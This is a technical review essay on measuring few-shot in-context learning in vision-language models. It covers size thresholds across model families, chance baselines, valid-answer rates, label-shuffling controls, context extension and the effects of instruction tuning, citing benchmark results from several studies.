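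Even this design can't make everything equal. Wu and colleagues estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size N and text tokens D. The best N grew roughly as computation to the power 0.65 and the best D as computation to the power 0.35, so the best D grows as N to the power 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. By this rule, a model ten times larger should have about 3.5 times as much text. Giving every size the same text therefore leaves larger models with less, relative to their ideal amount, than smaller ones. Giving each size its ideal amount would avoid this, but the models would then be trained on different amounts of text.

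### Families with more sizes

Newer families fill much of the gap between 7B and 72B. In the table, "A3B" means a model activates 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Family | Sizes | Vision encoder | Main problem for a size comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.5B, 7B, 72B | 0.4B at all sizes, trained with each backbone | No model between 7B and 72B |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B, 8B, 30B-A3B, 32B, 235B-A22B | 0.3B up to 4B, then 0.4B | Encoder changes between 4B and 8B |
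| InternVL3.5 | 1B, 2B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B, 38B, 241B-A28B | 0.3B up to 14B and in 30B-A3B; 5.5B in 38B and 241B-A28B | Encoder grows 18-fold between 14B and 38B |
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.4B, identical weights at all sizes | Narrow range of sizes |
| Molmo 2 | 4B, 8B | 0.4B, same design at both sizes | Only two sizes |

*Encoder details from Saxena and colleagues.*

Gemma 3 is the best family for holding vision constant across model sizes. Its developers froze the encoder during training, so all three models receive the same features for a given image. But the family has no model as small as LLaVA-OneVision's 0.5B or as large as its 72B.

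InternVL3.5 is the best choice for the lower part of the range. Its five smallest models have encoders of the same size and use backbones from one series, Qwen3. The backbones have 0.8, 2.0, 4.4, 8.2 and 14.8 billion parameters (*InternVL3.5*, 2025), so each is roughly twice as large as the one before. The family's 20B-A4B model doesn't belong in this series because its backbone is OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

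The next step, from 14B to 38B, is much less useful because the backbone roughly doubles again while the encoder grows from 0.3 to 5.5 billion parameters. If few-shot gain first appeared in the 38B model, either change could be responsible. Qwen3-VL can help separate the two because its 8B and 32B models use the same type of encoder. A jump over this size range in both families would point to the backbone, while a jump in InternVL3.5 alone would make the encoder a likelier cause.

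The two families also share backbones. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B both use Qwen3-32B, and there are similar pairs at 4B and 8B. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) uses these pairs to compare the encoders, and attributes differences in how the models handle images mainly to the encoders. However, the developers also used different image data and training recipes, which could contribute to these differences.

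Researchers should not fill gaps in a series of model sizes with models from an earlier version of the family, because this would confuse the effect of size with that of the training recipe. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 differ in their basic recipe. InternVL2.5 attached an encoder to a finished language model in two stages, while InternVL3 trains both parts together on text and images. InternVL3's developers also call this native multimodal pre-training, although they start from finished parts.

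### Which parameters to count

The size ratio between two models depends on what you count. LLaVA-OneVision's largest backbone has 144 times as many parameters as its smallest, but the whole model is only about 90 times larger because the encoder stays the same size. Training the largest backbone on text took only 84 times as much computation, by the usual estimate of six times the parameters times the tokens, because the smallest was trained on more text.

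Wu and colleagues leave embeddings, the table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. Qwen2's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens with 896 numbers each, so the table has 136 million parameters, more than a quarter of the 0.5B model. Without embeddings, the ratio between the largest and smallest backbones rises to nearly 200. How parameters are counted affects how steeply the few-shot gain appears to rise with size, but not whether there is a threshold, because the three models stay in the same order.

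In mixture-of-experts models, the choice can change the order. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a gating network G selects a few of them for each token. Yang and colleagues write the output y for a token vector x as

p = softmax(G(x)),  y = Σ pᵢ·Eᵢ(x),

where the softmax function turns the gate's scores into weights that add up to one. The sum includes only the experts Eᵢ with the highest weights. Their Qwen2-57B-A14B has 64 such experts in each layer and uses 8 of them for a given token, along with 8 more that process every token. It must store 57 billion parameters but activates only 14 billion at a time.

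The total number of parameters limits how much a model can store, while the number activated determines how much computation it does per token. In-context learning could depend on either. Qwen3-VL's 30B-A3B model has more than seven times as many total parameters as the 4B model but activates fewer. The family's largest model, 235B-A22B, also activates fewer parameters than the dense 32B model.

Saxena and colleagues tested how the measure of model size affects the number of inverse scaling cases. They looked for question categories in which the smaller model of a pair answered at least five more questions correctly, and found 375 cases among 10,434 comparisons. When they kept only pairs in which the larger model had at least twice the total parameters, 326 cases remained. When they required twice the activated parameters, 239 remained. Inverse scaling was about twice as common in the comparisons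 this second rule removed as in those it kept (6.1% against 2.9%). Many apparent failures of larger models therefore came from pairs in which the "larger" model did little more computation per token, or even less.

Activated parameters don't explain every such case. On a jigsaw task in BLINK, Qwen3-VL's 4B model scored 84% and the 30B-A3B model 60%, but the dense 32B model was also 22 points below the 4B. A study can avoid this problem by locating the threshold with dense models alone, then checking whether mixture-of-experts models fit it better by total or activated parameters.

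## Chance level, and why small models can score below it

Zong and colleagues' case for a threshold rests partly on small models scoring below chance. This can happen because the models are free to write any text, and an answer outside the expected set scores zero. On a multiple-choice test, even a model that knew nothing should guess some answers correctly. With free text, a model can fall below chance by wording its answers badly. If it then learns how to word them, its score climbs back to chance, which looks on a shot curve like learning the task.

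### Chance depends on the set of answers

Guessing evenly among m possible answers gives an average accuracy of 1/m, so the chance level depends on m. Zong and colleagues use two chance levels for fast binding. They describe chance for open-ended naming as effectively zero, since a model could write any word. But the dashed chance lines in their size comparison assume a choice among the available options, which gives 50% for two names. They note in the caption that models writing freely can score below the line.

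The prompt also affects which guesses a model can make. In *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the fast-binding test with five names instead of two. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B scored 19.5%, close to the 20% expected from guessing, whereas every model in Zong and colleagues' study scored 0%. The likely reason is that Huang and colleagues' prompt lists the permitted labels, so their model could pick one of the five names.

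With one picture per name, Huang and colleagues' model reached 80.0% and GPT-4.1 reached 96.5%, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B and GPT-4V scored only 12.7% and 14% in Zong and colleagues' test. The newer models may be better, and Huang and colleagues chose and arranged the demonstrations differently. But a list of names also makes answers such as "lion" less likely, which may account for part of the difference.

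Scores with different chance levels need a correction before anyone compares them. Huang and colleagues treat their model's best score, 98.5% with five names, as a tie with LLaVA-OneVision-72B's 98.7%, which came from the two-name version. One correction is to ask how much of the distance from chance c to a perfect score the accuracy A covers:

(A − c) / (1 − c).

This hardly matters near the ceiling, where the two models come out at 98% and 97%. It matters more at lower scores. GPT-4V's best score of 78% covers 56% of the distance from chance to a perfect score with two names, but would cover 72.5% with five. The correction can also change how much a missing input seems to matter. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), models answering questions about videos kept 51% of their accuracy without the video, but only 29% of their margin above chance.

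In a forced choice, the model must pick one of the listed options, so a score can't fall far below chance by accident. If a model scored 30% on the 400 yes-or-no pairs of Fast Matching, it would be doing worse than a guesser almost ever would. It would have to be telling matching pairs from non-matching ones and reversing its answers, and swapping every answer would raise its score to 70%.

This reasoning doesn't hold when models answer in free text. InternLM-XComposer2, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 49.9% on Fast Matching with one and two shots, then 0.9% with four. If the model had been forced to choose between "Yes" and "No", a score of 0.9% would mean that it judged about 99% of the pairs correctly and then reversed nearly every answer. It is far more likely that the model stopped writing "Yes" or "No".

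### Separating valid answers from correct ones

The valid-answer rate is the share of outputs that belong to the set of permitted answers, right or wrong. Call it v, and let a be the accuracy among those valid answers. Only a valid answer can be correct, so

A = v × a.

A model that gives a valid answer 40% of the time and guesses between two options scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Its valid answers are as accurate as guesses, but the score looks like a serious failure against a chance level of 50%. If demonstrations raise the share of valid answers to 100% and the model still guesses, its score rises to 50%. The few-shot gain is then 30 points, even though the model has learned nothing about which answer goes with which image.

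In *Visual Riddles* (2024), a multiple-choice benchmark of puzzling pictures, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose "cannot determine" for 20% of the riddles and got 48% of the rest right, so it scored 0.80 × 0.48, or 38%. Gemini Pro Vision chose it for only 3%, got 42% of the rest right and scored 41%. Gemini Pro Vision therefore scored higher overall, although it was less accurate on the riddles it answered. That doesn't prove it was worse at riddles, because Gemini Pro 1.5 may have avoided the hardest ones. The accuracy of valid answers can overstate the ability of a model that answers selectively, so it should be reported with the valid-answer rate.

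Because v can't exceed 1, a is always at least as large as A. A score reliably above the chance line is therefore evidence that the model can distinguish the answers, whatever its valid-answer rate. A score below the line is harder to interpret. The 0.5B model's 41.3% on fast binding could mean that it gave one of the two names 83% of the time and picked between them at random. It could equally mean that it gave one of them 60% of the time and was right in 69% of those cases, having learned part of the binding. Zong and colleagues report only accuracy, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

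### What the published scores suggest

Without valid-answer rates, one can still work out what the rates would have to be if the smaller models were only guessing. That means doubling each score on the two tasks with two possible answers:

| Task | Model | 1 shot | 2 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Matching | 0.5B | 18 | 70 | 100 | 96 |
| | 7B | 31 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Fast binding | 0.5B | 41 | 74 | 74 | 83 |
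| | 7B | 27 | 96 | 99 | 99 |

*Valid-answer rate in per cent, inferred from accuracy on the assumption that valid answers are guesses.*

If this reading is right, the 7B model's gains on these two tasks came almost entirely from giving more valid answers, and nearly all of that increase had happened by two shots. The readings that follow are also inferred from the scores, and checking the raw outputs could show that they are wrong.

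The firmest inference is that the 7B model gave the same answer for every pair on Fast Matching, where it scored exactly 50% in all six runs with four or five shots. A model guessing at random would get exactly 200 of 400 pairs right only about 4% of the time, so the chance of six such results is about four in a billion. LongVA-7B, another open model, also scored exactly 50% at all four shot counts that included demonstrations.

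An imbalance in the prompt is unlikely to have caused this, because each support item includes both a matching and a non-matching pair, according to the dataset description by Zong and colleagues. The order of the pairs may matter, though. Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* that models tended to copy the last demonstration's answer when the demonstrations resembled the query. If every prompt ended with the same kind of pair, copying would also produce a constant answer.

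On fast binding, LongVA-7B's score of 49.5% with five pictures per name looks like random choice between the two names. Other models of similar size levelled off near that score. With the same number of pictures, InternLM-XComposer2 scored 50.3%, OpenFlamingo-9B 54.5% and Qwen-VL-Chat 55.2%. A mixture of partial learning and invalid answers could produce 50% in one model, but is unlikely to produce similar scores in several.

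The operator puzzles have a different shortcut, which is to always add. A model that does this gets the 20 additions right, which are a third of the questions, plus any question where another operation happens to give the same result. There are 12 such coincidences among the 100 possible digit pairs, so 20 randomly chosen pairs should have two or three. Always adding should therefore get 22 or 23 questions right, or 37% or 38%.

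In the interleaved version, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and 72B, IDEFICS2-8B and InternLM-XComposer2.5 all scored exactly 38.3% (23 of 60) without demonstrations. Their identical scores suggest that all four read the digits correctly and added them. If so, 38.3% is the score to beat on this task.

The 7B model's fall to 15.0% with one demonstration is harder to interpret. Picking an operator at random would score about 36%, so the model did worse than guessing. Zong and colleagues report that models often applied the wrong operator on the interleaved puzzles, and sometimes repeated the first digit or joined the two, answering "12" for 1 and 2. If the permitted answers are the sum, the difference and the product, "12" is invalid, while a wrong operator gives a valid but incorrect answer. Either kind of error could explain the 7B model's score.

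### Gains from learning the answer format

Few-shot gains on established benchmarks nearly vanished when Zong and colleagues marked answers leniently. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, they used a language model to extract the answer from the tested model's output. On VizWiz, a language model judged whether the answer had the right meaning. For captions of COCO photographs, the strict measure was CIDEr, which rewards overlap with the wording of human captions, and the lenient measure was a model's rating from 1 to 10.

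| Test | Model | Strict marking, 0 → 8 shots | Lenient marking, 0 → 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | IDEFICS-9B | 0.5 → 21.0 | 22.5 → 23.5 |
| MathVista | OpenFlamingo-9B | 9.0 → 22.0 | 21.0 → 23.5 |
| VizWiz | OpenFlamingo-9B | 24.6 → 35.1 | 31.5 → 37.3 |
| VizWiz | Emu2-Chat | 31.1 → 42.7 | 35.7 → 42.0 |
| COCO captions | IDEFICS-9B | 71.6 → 98.5 | 6.15 → 6.22 |
| COCO captions | Otter | 86.2 → 100.5 | 5.60 → 5.56 |

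With demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B gained 20.5 points on MathVista under strict marking but one point under lenient marking. It could already answer about as many questions without demonstrations, but not in a form that earned credit under strict marking. The caption ratings barely changed either. On VizWiz, however, both models in the table kept more than half of their gain under lenient marking. The idea that demonstrations mostly teach format therefore fits MathVista and captioning better than VizWiz. Many VizWiz questions have no answer, so the models may have learned to say so more often, which would raise their scores under either kind of marking.

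Strict marking can greatly understate a model's ability. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025), GPT-4o scored 32% on VQAv2, a standard question-answering benchmark, under the official marking rules, and 88% after people corrected the marking. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) suggests giving models a few demonstrations to reduce this kind of penalty. The demonstrations are sensible for comparing what models know, but they inflate the result when the aim is to measure in-context learning.

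Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, worked out how much of the gain comes from format in text-only models. They sorted each output into one of three groups: outside the set of labels, inside it but worded in a way the marking script didn't recognise, or inside it and recognised. They then added five demonstrations and tracked how each output changed. When an output moved into the recognised group and was correct, they credited the demonstrations with teaching the label set or its wording. For outputs that were recognised both times, they calculated

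discrimination = (W − R) / N,

where W is the number that changed from wrong to right, R the number that changed from right to wrong, and N the number of all test items.

Across four models and nine classification datasets, demonstrations consistently helped models answer with labels from the permitted set, in the expected wording. Their effect on discrimination was much less consistent, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Demonstrations corrected many wrong answers but made a similar number of right ones wrong. Long and colleagues also found that listing the permitted labels in the instruction helped about as much as giving demonstrations.

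These results came from tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, which a model may already be able to do. In fast binding, a model can work out which invented name is right only from the demonstrations. Format learning can therefore raise accuracy to only 50% on the two-name version, so the 72B model's 98.7% must include real binding.

### Better measurements and controls

The simplest remedy is to save every output and report the valid-answer rate beside accuracy for each model size and number of shots. Researchers need to define the permitted answers before they look at the results. Counting how often each answer occurs would also help, because it would show whether the 7B model gave the same answer, "Yes" or "No", for all 400 pairs.

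For tasks with a fixed set of answers Y, researchers can also avoid free text altogether. They compute the probability that the model assigns to each permitted answer and take the most likely one:

ŷ = argmax over y in Y of Σ log p_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x\*, I, S),

where the sum runs over the tokens of answer y. *TaskVICL* (2026) restricts outputs to the listed categories in all its classification tests, including those without demonstrations. With this kind of scoring on fast binding, all three LLaVA-OneVision models should start at about 50% instead of zero. A gain would then mean that a model had learned something about which name belongs to which object.

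Likelihood scoring tends to give a lower total probability to names that split into more tokens, so the invented names should have the same number of tokens or the scores should be adjusted for length. If the prompt lists the options, their order can influence the choice, and the options can give away information about the answer, as *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) points out. Forced choice also does not measure whether a model can work out the answer format for itself, which is part of in-context learning in the broad sense. Reporting both kinds of score would keep that information.

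A model with a strong preference for one answer can still score 50% under likelihood scoring. To check whether such a model has information about the relationship, researchers can compare the probability it gives "Yes" for matching and non-matching pairs. If the 7B model's average probability of "Yes" is higher for matching pairs, it has some information that doesn't show in its final answers.

Shuffling the labels of the demonstrations tests whether the model uses the link between image and answer. The images, names and format all stay the same, but each demonstration gets a label at random. The useful quantity is the difference between the two scores:

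accuracy with true labels − accuracy with shuffled labels.

On two-name fast binding, shuffling should lower the 72B model's score from about 98% to about 50%. If the 7B model is only guessing between the names, its score should not change.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), text models kept up to 95% of their few-shot gain when the prompt had only the inputs or only the label set, as long as the format was right. Long and colleagues later found that incorrect labels reduced discrimination but hardly affected how well models picked up the label set and its wording. This is what we would expect if shuffling the labels removes the learned link between inputs and labels but leaves format learning in place.

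Bertini Baldassini and colleagues ran a similar control on images, mainly with IDEFICS-9B. They gave the model 16 demonstrations in which the original images were replaced with random ones. On image classification, where this has the same effect as shuffling the labels, accuracy fell close to its level with no demonstrations. On visual question answering, replacing or removing the images lowered the score by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, while replacing the questions with random ones lowered it by 9.5. So the model used the link between image and label when classifying images, but its few-shot gains on question answering were poor evidence that it was learning from images.

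The shuffle needs to be random. If experimenters swap two labels consistently, so that every "Yes" becomes "No", a model can learn to reverse its usual answer without using the demonstration images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) raises this objection to earlier experiments. Shuffled labels can also mislead a model that would otherwise answer correctly, so on familiar tasks the difference between the two scores includes the harm from wrong labels as well as the benefit of right ones.

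Small test sets need a stricter version of chance, especially when researchers report the best of several results. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the expected best accuracy is

(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ],

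with k running from 0 to n. For 100 questions with two options, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno tried 200 choices of demonstrations for each of six language models on 16 tasks, with one, two and four shots. The best choice beat ordinary chance in 255 of 288 cases, but 56 of those 255 didn't beat the stricter baseline.

This matters for Zong and colleagues' main results table, which gives each model's peak accuracy over all shot counts. On Fast Matching, the best of four scores from guessing would average about 52.6%, or 51.5% if each score is the mean of three independent runs. Mantis-Idefics2 peaked at 51.1% and Phi-3-Vision at 50.8%, so neither result is good evidence of learning, but LLaVA-OneVision-72B's 70.3% clearly is. On the 60 operator puzzles, the best of four scores from guessing would average about 40% in single runs, and the 7B LLaVA-OneVision model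 peaked above that, at 45.6%.

When some answers are correct more often than others, always giving the most common one scores higher than random guessing, whose expected score doesn't depend on those frequencies. Models tested on CLEVR counting should therefore be compared with one that always gives the most common count, whose score anyone can calculate from the released answers. When demonstrations resemble the query, a vote among their labels is even harder to beat. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found that their models did no better than such a vote.

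## Whether small models fail at learning, at seeing or at handling long prompts

A model can give valid answers and still score badly for reasons unrelated to learning from examples. To solve an interleaved operator puzzle from demonstrations, it has to read the digits, keep track of which images belong to which example, infer the operator and do the arithmetic. A weakness at any step lowers the score, and small weaknesses at several steps can combine to lower it a lot. Researchers can look for the weak step by changing one part of the test, such as replacing the images with text, and checking whether the score improves.

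### Text in place of images

Zong and colleagues rewrote some of their tasks as text, without images. For counting, they replaced each picture with a list of the objects in it and their attributes. They also converted both kinds of operator puzzle. They gave these versions to three models with backbones of about 7 billion parameters: InternLM-XComposer2, Qwen-VL-Chat and LLaVA-Next-7B, an earlier model from the LLaVA project.

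| Task | Model | Images: 0 shots | 1 | 8 | Text: 0 shots | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator Induction | InternLM-XComposer2 | 26.1 | 40.0 | 28.9 | 15.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 71.7 |
| | LLaVA-Next-7B | 10.6 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | InternLM-XComposer2 | 28.3 | 10.6 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 78.3 |
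| | Qwen-VL-Chat | 16.7 | 9.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| | LLaVA-Next-7B | 13.9 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 70.0 |
| CLEVR counting | InternLM-XComposer2 | 1.8 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
| | Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.0 | 29.8 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 53.5 |
| | LLaVA-Next-7B | 0.0 | 25.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 43.0 | 36.5 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

With eight demonstrations, the three models solve 68% to 83% of the operator puzzles in text but only 0% to 29% with images. On the interleaved version, they solve 67% to 78% in text and 4% to 6% with images. A model that always added would get 37% or 38%, so these models must be inferring the operator from the examples when the puzzles are in text. Their text scores are also higher than the 57.8% and 47.8% that LLaVA-OneVision's 72B model got on the two versions with images and eight demonstrations.

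A backbone of about 7 billion parameters is therefore large enough to infer an arithmetic operator from examples. If the same is true of LLaVA-OneVision's 7B backbone, any threshold between 7B and 72B on these puzzles applies to learning from examples that contain images, not to learning from examples in general. Zong and colleagues report no results on text versions of the puzzles for the LLaVA-OneVision models, although this test would require very few resources. It would be most useful for the 0.5B model, because none of these results show that such a small backbone can infer the operator even in text.

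Training on images doesn't seem to have damaged the backbones' ability to learn from text. On TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, eight demonstrations raised Qwen-VL-Chat from 43.6% to 72.6% and its text-only counterpart, QwenLM-7B, from 40.8% to 73.9%. The other two models also scored close to their text-only counterparts with eight demonstrations.

Replacing images with text means the model no longer has to see anything, and it also makes the prompt much shorter. Zong and colleagues think both changes contribute to the higher text scores. The one-shot scores help separate the two effects. A one-shot operator prompt contains only two images, which take up 1,152 tokens in LLaVA-Next, well within its 4,096-token limit. Even so, LLaVA-Next scores 6.1% with images and 40.0% with text, and Qwen-VL-Chat scores 10.0% and 45.0%. For these two models, much of the gap is present even when the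 prompt is short. For InternLM-XComposer2, the gap is only 10 points with one demonstration but grows to 54 with eight, so the length of the prompt or the number of images probably matters more.

The models can read at least some of the digits, since InternLM-XComposer2 solved 26% of the single-image puzzles without demonstrations. On the interleaved puzzles, its score fell to 10.6% when the prompt included a demonstration. Poor digit recognition alone would not explain this drop.

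Low scores on the image version of the counting task can't be due entirely to poor vision, because these models also count badly in text. Given a complete list of the objects and eight demonstrations, they got only 37% to 54% of the counts right, and two of the three models did slightly worse with eight demonstrations than with one.

### Extending the context window

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can process at once. Eight demonstrations and a query, with one image each, take up 5,184 tokens in LLaVA-Next, more than its window holds. Zong and colleagues used SelfExtend to expand the windows of LLaVA-Next-7B and VILA-7B from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000. Models represent word order by giving each token a numbered position, and they perform poorly when positions exceed the range used in training. SelfExtend keeps positions within that range by making groups of distant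 tokens share a position, and it requires no further training.

| Task | LLaVA-Next-7B: before → after | VILA-7B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast binding | 37.2 → 51.0 | 38.2 → 54.0 |
| CLEVR counting | 25.2 → 29.0 | 34.3 → 34.8 |
| Operator Induction | 10.6 → 11.7 | 28.3 → 28.3 |
| TextOCR | 24.7 → 26.0 | 30.2 → 29.7 |

*Best accuracy at any number of shots, in per cent.*

Fast binding improved by 14 to 16 points, but only to about the chance level of 50%, so the longer window probably helped the models to give valid answers, not to learn which name was which. (In another of Zong and colleagues' tables, LLaVA-Next scores 0.0% instead of 37.2% with four pictures per name, so the extension may have done more than this comparison suggests. The end point is the same.)

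On Operator Induction, both models did best with no demonstrations, before and after the extension. Zong and colleagues conclude that a long context is necessary for better in-context learning but not sufficient. SelfExtend is a limited test of this, because it lets a model take in a longer prompt without training it to use one. LLaVA-Next was also trained on one image at a time, so a prompt with nine images differs from its training data in the number of images as well as in length.

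Two other models allow a cleaner comparison, and their results show that prompt length can't be the main reason why models of this size fail at the puzzles. LongVA-7B has a context window of more than 200,000 tokens, far more than any of these prompts needs, but its accuracy on Operator Induction still fell from 18.3% without demonstrations to 8.3% with one and 3.9% with eight. IDEFICS-9B uses only 64 tokens per image, so the nine images in an eight-shot prompt take up just 576 tokens. Its accuracy was 11.7% without demonstrations and 11.1% with eight.

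Sometimes a longer prompt even helps. Zong and colleagues repeated the same demonstrations several times, which adds length but no information. On fast binding with one picture per name, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 0.5% when shown each demonstration once, 41.0% when shown it twice and 62.5% when shown it three times. The last score is 125 right answers out of 200, more than guessing would plausibly produce. One picture per name evidently contained enough information for some learning, but the model needed repetition to use it. Repetition made little difference on Operator Induction, where one-shot accuracy stayed between 5% and 13%.

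Prompt length doesn't seem to be the problem for LLaVA-OneVision's 7B model either. With one demonstration, an interleaved puzzle contains four images, or 2,916 visual tokens, less than half the maximum that Li and colleagues set in image training. Yet the model's accuracy falls from 38.3% to 15.0%. It probably read the digits correctly without demonstrations, and it gained from one demonstration when each puzzle was a single image. A likely problem is pairing the images, since the model may lose track of which two of the four digits belong to the question.

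### Familiar names in place of invented ones

Fast binding has a control in which the prompt uses the objects' real names. A model that recognises a lion can then answer correctly without learning anything from the demonstrations, except perhaps how to word its answer. It still has to see the pictures and handle a prompt with many images. If it does well with real names and badly with invented ones, it probably fails at learning the new names.

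| Model | Invented names | Real names |
|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-9B | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 55.2 | 88.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.5 | 67.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2.5 | 91.0 | 84.5 |
| Mantis-Idefics2 | 76.0 | 17.8 |

*Accuracy in per cent with five pictures per name, from Zong and colleagues.*

IDEFICS-9B and Qwen-VL-Chat fit this description well. In prompts of the same kind, they name about nine in ten pictures correctly when the names are real but do only slightly better than guessing when the names are new. This is the best evidence that some models of this size really fail at learning from image examples.

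The result for LLaVA-OneVision-7B is less clear. It scores only 67.2% with real names, so learning new words isn't its only problem. It may have trouble with several images at once, or it may call an object by a name that the marking doesn't accept. Mantis-Idefics2 shows that wording can matter a lot. It picks the right invented name 76% of the time, so it can tell the pictures apart, but it scores only 17.8% with real names. Comparing the three sizes would require real-name scores for the 0.5B and 72B models, which Zong and colleagues don't give.

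### Before and after instruction tuning

Most released models have gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and suitable replies after its main training. Zong and colleagues compared two tuned models with their untuned versions.

| Task | Qwen-VL (before) | Qwen-VL-Chat (after) | IDEFICS-9B before | IDEFICS-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast binding | 67.0 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 59.2 |
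| Operator Induction | 56.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 | 11.1 |
| Interleaved Operator Induction | 11.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| CLEVR counting | 26.0 | 30.2 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| TextOCR | 37.0 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 28.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent with eight shots, or five pictures per name on fast binding.*

Qwen-VL and Qwen-VL-Chat both start at 15.0% on Operator Induction. Qwen-VL improves steadily as demonstrations are added, to 26.7%, 36.7%, 46.7% and, with eight, 56.7%. Qwen-VL-Chat reaches only 25.0%. On fast binding with two pictures per name, Qwen-VL gets 79.5% and Qwen-VL-Chat 47.3%. So a model with a 7B backbone could learn both tasks from images, but after tuning much of that ability was lost or no longer showed.

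Qwen-VL's 56.7% nearly matches the 57.8% that LLaVA-OneVision's 72B model scored with eight demonstrations. Learning an operator from images therefore does not always take more than 7 billion parameters, though size may still be the deciding factor within the LLaVA-OneVision family.

IDEFICS-9B, by contrast, scored higher on four of the five tasks after tuning, although its operator scores were poor either way. Zong and colleagues describe their results as mixed, with a marginal advantage for untuned models as the number of shots grows. With only two pairs of models, it's hard to tell whether Qwen-VL-Chat is an exception or whether something in its tuning data caused the loss.

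The same tuning might weaken in-context learning more in small models than in large ones. In a size comparison, the small models would then look as if they had never had the ability. All three LLaVA-OneVision models were trained heavily on questions and answers, and nobody has published their few-shot scores from before that training. Researchers could test the models after each training stage to find out whether the gap between 7B and 72B was there from the start.

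### Demonstrations that contradict what a model knows

Deliberately wrong demonstrations can also show whether a model learns from them. In *From Introspection to Best Practices*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked yes-or-no questions about pictures, such as whether an image contains two cats. They reversed the answers in the eight demonstrations but scored the test answers against the truth. A model that follows the demonstrations should therefore score below 50%, while one that relies on what it sees and knows should score above it.

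Xu and colleagues tested six open models without instruction tuning, from OpenFlamingo-4B to IDEFICS-80B, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o. No model followed the reversed answers when the demonstrations were drawn at random or chosen for similar images. When the demonstrations were chosen for similar wording, the accuracy of all six open models dropped well below 50%, while GPT-4o kept giving true answers. They suspect that GPT-4o detected the reversal but that its safety training stopped it from giving false answers.

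The open models behaved alike from 4 to 80 billion parameters, so there is no sign of a size threshold in that range. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments with text that did find one. In those experiments, a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters kept to its prior knowledge, while the 540-billion-parameter version followed reversed labels.

The open models may not have learned to reverse their answers, though. If questions with similar wording tend to have the same true answer, a model can score below 50% by copying the answers in the demonstrations, without using the test image. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the reversal mainly from the text.

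They also tried two tasks that rarely appear in training. In one, the image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the model should say so. In the other, the model has to count a letter in a word shown as a picture, such as the r's in "strawberry".

| Model | Unanswerable questions: 0 → 8 shots | Counting letters: 0 → 8 shots |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 12.0 → 76.2 | 19.6 → 70.2 |
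| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.6 → 37.4 | 68.8 → 78.6 |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 17.4 → 73.2 | 9.4 → 60.4 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 0.6 → 61.4 | 60.6 → 75.0 |
| Emu1-14B | 0.4 → 37.6 | 24.6 → 79.4 |
| IDEFICS-80B | 2.0 → 59.6 | 36.4 → 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 → 33.4 | 77.4 → 91.4 |

*Accuracy in per cent, with randomly chosen demonstrations.*

All the models improved on both tasks, and the smallest gained more than the 80B model. However, every test question in the first task was unanswerable, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenFlamingo-4B may simply have learned to refuse. Always giving the most common count might also score well in the second task, but Xu and colleagues don't report a score for that strategy. The gains show that small models respond strongly to demonstrations, but not that they learn how the answer depends on the image.

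### Demonstrations for tasks that need none

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, that current models don't properly use the information in demonstrations. They tested open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on questions about everyday scenes, text in images and science.

They report results for the 3B, 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL on three of their benchmarks. They took each model's best score with one, two, four or eight demonstrations and subtracted its score without any. The nine differences range from −3.4 to +0.4 points, so no model gained much at any size, even though picking the best of four scores favours the demonstrations.

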